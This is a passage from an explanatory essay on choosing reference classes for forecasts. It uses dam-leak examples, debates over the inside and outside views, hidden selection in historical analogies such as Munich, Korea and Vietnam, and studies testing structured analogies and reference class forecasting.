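(The two dams are already among the 40 in class A, so this counts them twice. Leaving them out of A changes 17 and 30 per cent to 15 and 29.)

A large *m* is reasonable if the ground under an earth dam usually makes little difference to whether it leaks. The engineers can check this by comparing the leak rates of earth dams on clay, granite and gravel. If the rates are similar, limestone may not matter much either. The more they differ, the smaller *m* should be. But limestone could be unlike all three, and someone also has to decide that the type of ground, rather than the dam's height or the builder's age, is the right way to divide the cases.

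The engineers now have to choose *m* and the class to shrink towards, instead of choosing one of three classes. This is an improvement, because the estimate uses all the dams in the chosen classes and anyone who disagrees can see how a different *m* changes it. But their choice can still affect what they should do. Suppose they could prevent a leak by injecting cement into the rock for 2 million, and a leak would cost 10 million. The cement is worth buying if the probability of a leak is above 20 per cent. If they shrink towards class A, they should buy it when *m* is 2 but not when *m* is 10.

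### Inside and outside views

The engineers could also ignore past dams and work out how water will move through this one. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo called this sort of forecast, which is based on the details of the case, an *inside view*. With an *outside view*, the forecaster largely ignores those details and uses the statistics of a class of similar cases.

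One example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked about similar teams he had known and recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate had been no longer than anyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

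The expert knew about the earlier teams but had not thought to use them. This is a good argument for looking at past cases, but it does not show which cases to look at when several classes give different answers. (How accurate such forecasts have been in general is a separate question.)

The terms later became popular among people who argue about the future of AI. In an email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, 2005) denied that anyone could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought an outside view needed data that were nearly "independent and identically distributed", like repeated rolls of one die. He thought analogies with past situations fell short of this, and that people tended to choose them after deciding what the result ought to be. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

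Hanson had a point, since curriculum teams are not much like rolls of a die either. A more reasonable test is whether the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. A new curriculum team would probably meet this test, but it is much harder to argue that the arrival of human-level AI would.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end arguments, as if it were against the rules to keep discussing the details. He allowed that stopping might be justified in some cases, such as when repeated experiments have tested the exact question and found a large effect.

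A related habit is called "reference class tennis". The owner of the new dam says that only 10 per cent of earth dams leak. A farmer downstream answers that 30 per cent of dams on limestone do. The owner replies that none of this builder's dams has ever leaked, and the farmer then cites dams finished behind schedule. They can go on as long as they can think of new classes, because neither has given a reason to prefer one class to another.

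Defenders of the outside view reply that the inside view has the same fault. Someone who models the flow of water also chooses what to include, and a long chain of inferences can go wrong at many points. They accept that outside views fail, but say that inside views fail more often. They also deny that citing a past rate is an attempt to stop the discussion, since the other person can still explain why this case is different. This seems right about the owner's first remark, that 10 per cent of earth dams leak. It is a good way to begin, and the farmer's reply about limestone gives the owner new information. The game becomes useless when the owner and the farmer stop asking what difference each property makes.

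Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained instead that the term had come to mean too many things. People used it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias or distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same model of when advanced AI would arrive. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He had heard someone argue that people must use the outside view to predict AI rapidly surpassing humans because nobody has seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, since an outside view works best when there are many past cases.

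He stopped using the term and named the method instead, for example "I am extending a trend" or "I am deferring to the market". He kept "reference class" for large sets of closely similar cases and used "analogy" when the cases were few or only weakly similar. By that standard, the 40 earth dams might be a reference class, but the two earth dams on limestone are only an analogy.

One reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to drop those words, and said that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another still found it useful to have separate terms for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own, and said that much depended on whether the ban had helped or harmed real conversations. Nobody seems to have measured this. In a written forecast, at least,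 naming the method takes only a few words and lets the reader check whether the number is based on any past cases.

### Narrowing the choice

The owner and the farmer could get further by asking why dams leak. Venn admitted that in practice people would judge the consumptive Englishman as a consumptive, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. He called this an "alien" consideration because it does not come from the statistics. Others have wanted to make causal considerations central. In *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, the philosopher James Fetzer argues that a property's relevance to an explanation should depend on its causal relevance, and that a difference in frequency is not enough.

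Limestone can contribute to a dam's failure because water dissolves it and can open channels under the dam. If the dam is made of earth, water moving through those channels may wash the earth away. So the engineers have reason to expect the combination to be worse than either property alone, which they could not learn from the totals for A and B. Finishing behind schedule might matter too, if the builders hurried the last stage, but the farmer would need to show that they did.

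Knowing the cause can also add cases to the class. The Teton Dam in Idaho, an earth dam, collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was first filling. It stood on volcanic rock, so it does not belong in a class of dams on limestone. But the rock was full of open cracks, and water flowing through them helped wash out the dam's core. If the danger comes from cracks and channels, the engineers should replace "earth dams on limestone" with "earth dams on rock that water can flow through". The class would then include dams like Teton and could exclude any dam whose limestone turned out to be solid.

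Engineers may disagree about causes, however, and a plausible mechanism may have only a small effect. Another check is to leave out each past case in turn, predict it from the others, and compare the prediction with what happened. The *Brier score* measures the error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a leak, 0 for no leak). It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

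The narrowest class contains only the two earth dams on limestone, so the forecast for each comes from the other. The dam that leaked gets a forecast of 0 per cent and the one that didn't gets 100 per cent, for an average score of 1. The other earth dams give forecasts of 3/39 and 4/39, for an average score of 0.43. The other dams on limestone give 2/9 and 3/9, for an average of 0.36. The narrowest class therefore has the worst possible score, although the engineers most wanted to know its rate.

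Two cases are far too few to show that class B is best, and a forecaster who had said 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.25, better than any of the classes. A more useful test would cover hundreds of dams on every kind of ground and compare rules for choosing a class, such as "use the narrowest class with at least ten cases" or "shrink with *m* = 10". If builders learn from earlier leaks, the engineers should predict the outcome for each dam using only dams filled before it. They also need to hold back some dams to test the rule they pick, because the best of many rules will look better than it is on the cases used to pick it. A rule that works well for dams in general may still fail for an unusual one.

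If several classes remain defensible, the engineers can report all of them. They might write that the rate is 10 per cent among earth dams, 30 per cent among dams on limestone, and one in two among dams that were both, and that shrinking the last figure towards the first gives 17 to 30 per cent. The spread from 10 to 50 per cent shows how much the answer depends on the class. It is not a range within which the true probability must lie, since another class might give 5 or 70 per cent, and readers also need the number of cases behind each rate. (Someone who reports only one class may have chosen it for its result, or may not have noticed that there was a choice.)

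Sometimes the spread in the reported rates does not affect the decision. If a leak would cost 40 million, the cement is worth buying at any probability above 5 per cent, and all the reported rates are higher than that. If a leak would cost 10 million, the threshold is 20 per cent, and some classes give rates above it while others give rates below it. The engineers could then drill into the limestone to find out whether water can flow through it, which may be more useful than further debate about 48 other dams.

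## How the choice of properties can be hidden

If the dam's owner reports only that 10 per cent of earth dams leak, a reader can't tell that counting dams on limestone would have tripled the figure, whether or not the owner left them out on purpose.

*Hidden selection* is an unstated, untested choice of properties, cases or thresholds that affects a conclusion. In *open selection*, the analyst states the choice so that others can try a different one. Every analogy involves selection, because two events that matched in every respect would be one event. *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms. So the owner can be criticized for not saying that he chose a class of dams, but not for choosing one.

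Some unstated choices are harmless. If the leak rate is 10 per cent among dams over 10 metres high and also among those over 15, it hardly matters that the owner forgot to mention height. But an analyst can state her choice and still hide how she made it. If she writes "I counted earth dams finished since 1960", readers learn which dams she counted, but not that she tried six other starting years first.

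### Where hidden selection enters

Selection can begin when a past case comes to mind, before anyone compares it with the present. In the early months of the First World War, Woodrow Wilson feared that disputes over American rights at sea would lead to war with Britain. *Analogies at War*, by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992), quotes Wilson's observation that he and James Madison were the only two Princeton men to have become president, and that the circumstances of the War of 1812, which Madison fought against Britain, now ran parallel to his own. British interference with American shipping was a real similarity. The shared university was irrelevant, but it may have helped Wilson think of Madison instead of the many presidents who had quarrelled with Britain and stayed at peace.

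Someone who already has a past case in mind may choose properties that favour it. When Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared this to Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland. He saw both as first steps in a larger plot. President Eisenhower did not accept the comparison and worried more about British and French imperial pretensions. Eden could also have listed Nasser's offer to compensate the canal company's shareholders. That property might have led him to compare the seizure to Mexico's takeover of foreign oil companies in 1938, which did not start a war.

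Thresholds are easier to overlook because they are often built into an ordinary word, such as "war". Many political scientists say that democracies do not fight wars with each other, and many of them count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. In 1999 India and Pakistan, which both had elected governments, fought over mountain posts near Kargil in Kashmir. India officially counts 527 of its own dead and Pakistan counts 453, for a total of 980, which is 20 short of the threshold. Other estimates of Pakistan's losses are much higher and would put the total well above 1,000. If the threshold isn't mentioned, people who hear that democracies never fight each other won't know that the claim may depend on such a small difference in the death count.

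People can also dismiss a difference without explaining why it does not matter. While considering a massive intervention in Vietnam, Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note that began "To give in = another Munich." *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) reports that Johnson's old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich. The note does not show that Johnson had heard this objection or how he answered it.

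The last route is a failure to look for cases without the outcome. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. They compared the temperatures of earlier flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage. Some of those flights had been warm and others cold, so there was no obvious pattern. After the shuttle broke apart and killed its crew of seven, a presidential commission added the flights without damage. Only 3 of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F (19°C) or above had damage, compared with all 4 of the colder ones. (Disclosing only some AI incidents can leave a similar gap.)

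### How often chance produces a perfect record

Suppose an analyst lists ten properties of a current crisis and chooses three of them to look for in past crises. She can choose the three in (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways. Suppose also that exactly three past crises match each set of three properties, and that a fair coin decided whether each crisis ended well or badly, so the properties had no effect on the outcome.

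For any one set, the probability that all three crises ended badly is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. On average, then, 120/8 = 15 of the sets contain only crises that ended badly, and another 15 contain only crises that ended well. A pessimist and an optimist could each cite three cases from the same history that all support their view, without misreporting any of them.

Some crises must belong to more than one of the 120 sets, but this overlap does not change the average number of sets with only bad endings. It can make that number vary more. In one possible arrangement, there are 36 crises with five of the ten properties each, every set contains exactly three crises, and each crisis belongs to ten sets. The number of sets with only bad endings then has a standard deviation of about 8, compared with 3.6 if the sets were independent. The analyst might find 7 such sets or 23, but would rarely find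 none.

A perfect record is much harder to find by chance when each set contains more cases:

| Past cases in each set | Probability that all ended badly | Expected number among 120 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 15 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.12 |

Thresholds have the opposite effect because they add choices. If each property had two defensible thresholds, each set of three would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, or 960 in all. If each version still picked out three crises, about 120 versions would pick out only crises that ended badly.

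The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in "The Garden of Forking Paths" (2013) that an analyst can have this problem after doing only one analysis, if she would have done a different one had the data been different. In their view, she doesn't need to have tried every set of properties and reported the one she likes best.

Suppose an analyst reads about past crises and notices that three countries with fixed exchange rates, foreign debts and new governments all defaulted. Those properties seem relevant, so she counts the three cases and reports that all of them ended badly. If the three countries had recovered, she might have decided that falling property prices mattered instead of new governments, and counted three other crises. She can truthfully say that she made only one count, but the outcomes influenced which count she made. If each case independently had an even chance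 of ending badly, the probability of three bad endings would have been 1/8 had she fixed the properties beforehand. Because she chose them after seeing the outcomes, the probability of finding some set of three cases that all ended badly could be far higher.

Nobody can say exactly how much higher, because nobody knows what she would have done if history had gone differently. She can still sensibly choose properties after seeing what happened, as long as she then tests them on other cases.

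### Experiments with irrelevant and selective details

The calculation assumes that people choose, or at least could choose, properties for bad reasons. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant details affect people's judgements. He first asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

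He then asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an imaginary international crisis. The versions they read contained incidental reminders of different wars. In one, officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and in another, in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. The students recommended a more forceful response when the reminders were of the Second World War than when they were of Vietnam.

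The sports results have an innocent explanation, since a coach might assume that nobody would mention a famous professional without a reason. The students' advice is harder to explain this way, because the name of a building has no bearing on whether intervention will work. Still, 42 students reading about an invented country are very different from a cabinet that argues for weeks. The difference in advice also does not show whether the reminders made the crisis seem more like the 1930s or just brought the 1930s to mind. If they just brought the 1930s to mind, asking the students how similar the two situations were would not have revealed the influence.

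*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) reviewed other experiments and concluded that superficial similarities strongly affect which past case people recall. Once people have recalled a case, they pay more attention to how its parts fit together, including what caused what. They can therefore reason carefully about a precedent that came to mind because of a superficial similarity.

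Their own experiments concerned the second stage. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, they asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to assume that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler. The students then had to say who or what in the Second World War corresponded to President Bush, Iraq, the United States, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Of the 122 students who attempted this, 80 left out important answers or gave unusual ones, so the main analysis covers only 42.

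Even those 42 disagreed about what the analogy meant. Twenty-one matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the America of 1991 with wartime America, while 13 matched Bush with Winston Churchill and America with Britain. Only 8 mixed the two, for example by matching Bush with Churchill but America with wartime America. So 81 per cent matched Bush with the leader of the country they matched with America.

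The match chosen for America also affected other answers. Of the 16 students who matched America with wartime America and gave a match for Saudi Arabia, 8 chose Britain. None of the 7 who had already matched America with Britain chose it again for Saudi Arabia, and most of them suggested France. Each student's answers may have seemed well supported because they fitted together, but a different first match would have produced another set that fitted together just as well.

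In the second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but they emphasised different leaders and countries. For instance, one described how Churchill inspired the British and stressed that America did not enter the war until Japan bombed it. Fifty students gave a single usable match for both Bush and the United States, and 44 of them (88 per cent) kept the leader and country together:

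| What the history emphasised | Chose Roosevelt and America | Chose Churchill and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt and America | 11 | 1 |
| Churchill and Britain | 2 | 11 |
| Roosevelt and Britain | 6 | 1 |
| Churchill and America | 1 | 11 |

The last two histories were meant to produce mixed answers, but most students based their answer on the leader and chose that leader's country. The first two show how effective a selection of true facts can be. A student who checked each sentence of the Churchill history would have found no errors, but would not have learned how much Roosevelt had done to supply the Allies.

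Spellman and Holyoak didn't ask these students whether America should fight, so the experiments don't show that the different matches would have led to different policies. They also told all of them to start from the comparison with Hitler. In an actual debate, people can reject that comparison, and those who saw the Gulf as another Vietnam did.

### The Korean analogy in 1965

On 21 July 1965, President Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against sending them, and three other advisers attacked his arguments. According to the meeting notes that Khong quotes, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge then asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

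Officials had also been comparing Vietnam with Korea. In 1950 communist North Korea had invaded the South, and American troops had helped to drive the invaders out. If North Vietnam was doing the same thing, American troops might save South Vietnam too. But Ball had warned in a memorandum the previous October that South Vietnam was not Korea. A large army had openly crossed the border in 1950, and the United Nations had supported the defence of the South. In Vietnam the fighting had grown gradually from an insurgency, and the South had no such support from the UN.

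*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011) argues that major communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the war in Vietnam had local roots. On that account, officials were right that the Korean War was directed from outside but wrong to expect the same of Vietnam. If many South Vietnamese were fighting for reasons of their own, repelling an outside army would not end the war. The Korean comparison made it easy to leave local causes off the list of properties to compare, because they had mattered less in Korea.

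Truman decided to defend South Korea in 1950 partly because the invasion reminded him of the aggression of the 1930s. Officials who cited both Munich and Korea in 1965 were therefore partly citing the same comparison twice, rather than two independent precedents.

Perhaps, however, none of these comparisons affected the decision. Leaders may decide to fight for other reasons, such as fear of looking weak, and then choose a precedent to persuade the public. Spellman and Holyoak thought it would be no great exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy in 1991, but on this rival view, Bush wanted the war before he chose the comparison with Hitler.

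Khong answers that leaders use analogies to think as well as to justify. To support this, he interviewed senior officials and studied declassified documents. He found that officials used historical analogies in private as well as in public, which would be odd if they were only for persuading voters. (A private meeting has an audience too, though, and Lodge was certainly trying to persuade Johnson.)

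His more important argument concerns the kind of war Johnson chose. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in late 1950, when American forces came close to China's border. An official thinking about Korea would therefore have reason both to intervene in Vietnam and to avoid provoking China. This fits Johnson's decision to send more ground troops and increase the bombing gradually, while rejecting an all-out air attack. If Johnson had only wanted an excuse for war, he could just as well have used Munich, which gave no reason for caution about China.

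This is good evidence that the comparison with Korea was more than a slogan, but it does not show how much difference the comparison made. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, so Johnson had reasons for caution even if he never thought about Korea. The interviews are also less reliable than the documents, because officials were explaining a failed war about twenty years later.

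Leaders can use the same analogy to help reach a decision and then to sell it. The distinction matters for preventing hidden selection because a sincere analyst may change her mind when a colleague points out a property she missed, while an advocate who has already chosen the conclusion can look for another property that supports it.

### Ways to expose a hidden choice

The most direct remedy is to choose the properties before anyone knows the outcomes. The analyst writes down the outcome she wants to predict, the properties and thresholds, where she will look for cases, and how she will turn the results into a forecast. She gives a dated copy to someone else and only then looks up how the cases ended. If she changes the plan later, she reports both versions.

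Listing the important properties in a dated plan before looking at the outcomes works well for obscure cases and for events that have not finished yet. It works badly for famous cases, because anyone listing the important properties of the Munich agreement already knows what Hitler did next. A dated plan also doesn't show that the properties are good ones, and someone can still write five plans and show readers only the one that worked.

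A second remedy is to code the cases blind. One person collects what observers knew at the time and removes the names, dates and outcomes. Another uses these summaries to record which properties each case has, while a third keeps the list of outcomes. They combine the properties and outcomes only after the coding is complete. This helps because people commonly change their view of which details were relevant after learning how an event ended, often without realising it.

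But a coder who reads about a dictator demanding a German-speaking border region will recognise Munich even if the names are changed. Removing more detail would disguise the case better but might also remove the properties she needs to code. The person who writes the summaries has also already chosen what to include, as Spellman and Holyoak did when they wrote accurate histories with different emphases. Blind coding cannot reveal that selection or a poor choice of cases.

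Someone who disagrees with the forecast can help choose the cases. The two sides first agree on what they are predicting and which properties a past case must have. Each then nominates cases, and neither may reject one that has those properties. The opponent has a strong incentive to find cases such as Hatay, where a state took a disputed territory and then stopped.

Something like this happened informally during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a surprise air strike. Others objected that this would be Pearl Harbor in reverse, with the United States as the attacker. Khong reports that Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because of that comparison and partly for fear of repeating the mistakes of 1914. Ball later claimed to have raised the Pearl Harbor objection first. But an opponent's cases help only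 if someone takes them seriously, and in 1965 Ball's warnings about Vietnam did not prevail. Two opponents may also overlook the same cases, for instance if both know only the wars their own country fought.

It is also worth dropping one property at a time to see whether the result depends on it. Suppose that three past banking crises shared a fixed exchange rate, foreign debts and a new government, and all three ended in default. The analyst removes each property in turn and counts again:

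| Properties kept | Cases | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 3 | 3 |
| without the fixed exchange rate | 8 | 5 |
| without the foreign debts | 9 | 4 |
| without the new government | 7 | 7 |

She can leave out the new government, since the record is still perfect without it and now covers seven cases. The other two properties matter to the result, so she has to explain why. If she says that a country with foreign debts is more likely to default when its currency falls, a critic at least has a specific claim to examine.

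This check can miss the importance of properties that overlap. If the countries on her list with a fixed exchange rate were the same ones that had a law against devaluation, she could drop either property without changing the count and conclude that neither was important, even though dropping both might change it a great deal. The check also can't reveal properties that were never listed, such as the local roots of the war in Vietnam.

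The most thorough method is to run every defensible version of the analysis. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson describe it in "Specification Curve Analysis" (2020). The analyst lists all the reasonable, distinct combinations of choices. She then calculates the result for each and plots the results in order of size, showing which choices produced which results. Finally, she tests whether the results as a whole are stronger than chance would produce. For example, they tested the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They ran 1,728 versions of the analysis and found that the claim was not robust.

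For the final step, the analyst of 36 crises could shuffle the outcomes among the crises thousands of times and recount each time. If 18 of the crises ended badly, the shuffled histories will average 13.7 sets with only bad endings. (This is slightly below the coin-toss average of 15 because shuffling always keeps exactly 18 bad endings, while coin tosses can produce more.) If the real history has 16 such sets, it looks much like the shuffled ones. If it has 50 and hardly any shuffled history has that many, at least some of the properties are probably connected with the outcome.

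With only six or seven past cases, this test usually can't distinguish a real connection from luck. It also can't correct for crises missing from the records. And someone has to decide which versions are defensible, so an advocate could add dozens of weak ones to obscure a result he dislikes.

The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad also objected in 2021 that, if there are good reasons to think one version is right and the rest are wrong, including the rest makes the result look less certain than it is. For example, if dams fail because water flows through cracked rock, most lists of properties that ignore the rock may fail to predict leaks, but their failure is no evidence against that explanation. The engineers would do better to leave those lists out of the main analysis, as long as they say which ones they left out and why.

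## How well forecasts from past cases have done

Researchers have tested whether past cases help by comparing forecasts that use them with forecasts that do not. Most of these tests found some improvement, but few can show that the past cases caused it.

### Structured analogies

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong suspected that people who look for an analogy stop at the first one that supports what they already expect. They cited the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

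Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to prevent this:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the target case and lists its possible outcomes. Advice should come from unbiased people, or from people with opposing biases.
2. The administrator recruits experts who probably know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as she can.
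4. She lists how each case resembles the target and how it differs, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. She also picks the possible outcome of the target that is closest to how the past case ended.
5. The administrator takes the case she rated highest and forecasts the outcome she matched with it. If two cases tie, the administrator uses the outcome that her cases support most.

In one of the test cases, a telephone company made a hostile bid for a rival. On a completed questionnaire, an expert listed a bank takeover rated 8, a merger of government agencies rated 4 and a merger of two facilities rated 3. Only the highest-rated case determines the forecast. The expert matched the bank takeover with "the bid succeeds at about the price offered", so the forecast is that outcome.

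The test used eight real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong disguised some of them and discarded eight answers from experts who recognised the conflict anyway. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), an earlier draft of the article, gives the results for each conflict. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "Chance" is the percentage expected from picking outcomes at random.

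| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| artists' sit-in | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| athletes' pay demand | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| investment in new technology | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| plan for selling appliances | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| dispute over a river dam | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
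| nurses' pay | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| average | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but eight is a small sample. The differences between the last two columns add up to 109 percentage points. If the procedure had no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, 11 give a total of 109 or more, so the probability of doing this well by chance is about 4 per cent. Including equally large totals in the opposite direction doubles the count to 22, which raises the probability to about 9 per cent.

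Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The unaided forecasts included 44 by experts who were asked for analogies but could not think of any. These forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so including them did not inflate the overall result. But such experts made all eight unaided forecasts for the takeover and the dam dispute. The dam dispute showed the largest gain in the table, perhaps because the experts who could think of a similar dispute already knew more about the subject. Without those two conflicts, the average gain falls from 14 points to 10.

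Experts forecast correctly 60 per cent of the time when they thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, compared with 39 per cent otherwise. The 60 per cent comes from only 23 forecasts. If 14 of them were right, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 80 per cent. Which forecasts fell into this group also depended on what the experts had experienced and could remember, so the result does not show that asking someone for a second analogy will improve her forecast. General experience did not help, as specialists with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than people with less.

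There is better evidence for using a rule to make the forecast. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, and 42 per cent of these were right. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted her own analogies, the forecast was right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Green and Armstrong had chosen the rule before they knew how accurate it was. They later tried four ways of combining all the analogies instead of using just the closest, and each was right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time.

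The rule removes the expert's discretion only at the last step. An expert who expects a takeover to succeed can still remember mainly successful takeovers and give them high ratings.

Green got better results with *simulated interaction*, which doesn't use past cases. People play the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. When students played the roles, 62 per cent of 105 forecasts were right. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), an INFORMS press release, gives the reduction in error as 47 per cent for simulated interaction and 39 per cent for structured analogies. The gap was wider than these figures suggest, because the 39 per cent covers only experts who thought of at least two analogies. Across all the structured-analogies forecasts, the reduction compared with chance was about 25 per cent. Role-playing may have an advantage in conflicts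 because the parties keep reacting to each other, which is hard for one person to work out.

### Other tests of analogies

Green and Armstrong found little earlier evidence. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 123 people estimated how long they would take to finish a computer assignment, and most were too optimistic. People who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they described how those tasks related to the assignment, and they were about twice as likely to finish before the time they had predicted. Like the curriculum expert in Kahneman's team, they made better use of what they already knew once someone asked. But a 1993 test of a method for predicting sales promotions from earlier ones found it no more accurate than an experienced buyer.

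A later test used questions about quantities. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government programmes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and twenty recalled and rated analogies. Another five met, shared their analogies and agreed on joint forecasts. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

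| Question | True figure | Unaided | Analogies | Restaurant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| weeks until half had joined | 3.5 | 214 | 146 | 71 |
| parents trained | 52% | 47 | 41 | 5 |
| parents certified | 31% | 56 | 44 | 36 |
| parents who took the free broadband | 15% | 146 | 191 | 100 |
| average | | 95 | 87 | 43 |

The experts with analogies had an average error 8.4 per cent lower than that of the unaided experts, but this difference depends on a single question, the one about weeks. Without it, the average error is 72 per cent for the experts with analogies and 65 per cent for the unaided experts, so analogies appear to make forecasts worse. This was also a weaker version of the procedure, because the experts made the final forecasts themselves, with no fixed rule, and recalled only about one analogy each.

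The restaurant group did much better than either, which seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration did not help. Its members pooled three analogies for one programme and four for the other, so they had more to work with. But all five were highly expert, and before the discussion their individual forecasts were already better on average than those of the twenty who had worked alone with analogies. Averaging their forecasts might also have produced some of the further improvement, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. With one group and five questions, nobody can tell how much the discussion itself contributed.

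Ten other experts used the *Delphi method*, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their average error was 27 per cent lower than the unaided experts', although nobody had asked them for analogies. An organisation with a few more hours to spend on a forecast may therefore gain more by combining several people's opinions than by collecting precedents, though it could do both.

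### Turning past overruns into a budget

In *reference class forecasting*, planners use the errors in past estimates to correct a new one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined the idea in 1979, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues developed it for large public works. Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

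Suppose that engineers estimate that a railway will cost £100 million, not counting any allowance for risk. For each completed railway in the reference class, the forecaster calculates:

overrun = (actual cost / estimated cost) − 1

She then sorts the overruns from lowest to highest and decides how much risk of going over budget is acceptable. The overrun at that point in the list is the *uplift*, the percentage to add to the new estimate. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared for the UK Department for Transport, uses data from 355 rail projects. Half of them had overruns of 19 per cent or less, and 80 per cent had overruns of 60 per cent or less. If the new railway is like those in the class, a budget of £119 million would have about an even chance of being enough, and one of £160 million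 about an 80 per cent chance.

The uplift is based on the whole range of past results, which can matter more than the typical result. Among 5,303 information technology projects, the median overrun was zero, so a manager who planned only for the typical result would set aside no extra money. But one project in five overran by more than 50 per cent.

Like the engineers with their dams, the forecaster still has to choose between a very small class and a less similar one. Only 18 of the 355 rail projects were British. If she uses those alone, the two budgets become £112 million and £168 million. For bridges and tunnels, the uplift needed for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget is 62 per cent among all 117 projects and 107 per cent among the six British ones.

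Several tests have compared reference class forecasting with other methods. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method predicted both cost and time better than two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a random possible cost for each part of a project and adds up the draws. Earned value management projects the final cost from the work done and money spent so far. But the comparison used data from a single construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles.

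Larger tests in the review are also mostly favourable. Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 building projects in Turkey and found that the method improved on ordinary cost estimates. It gave the most accurate forecasts early on, but statistical models did better once the design was finished. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt the method, perhaps because existing estimates were already fairly accurate. An uplift can help only where past estimates have been consistently wrong in the same direction.

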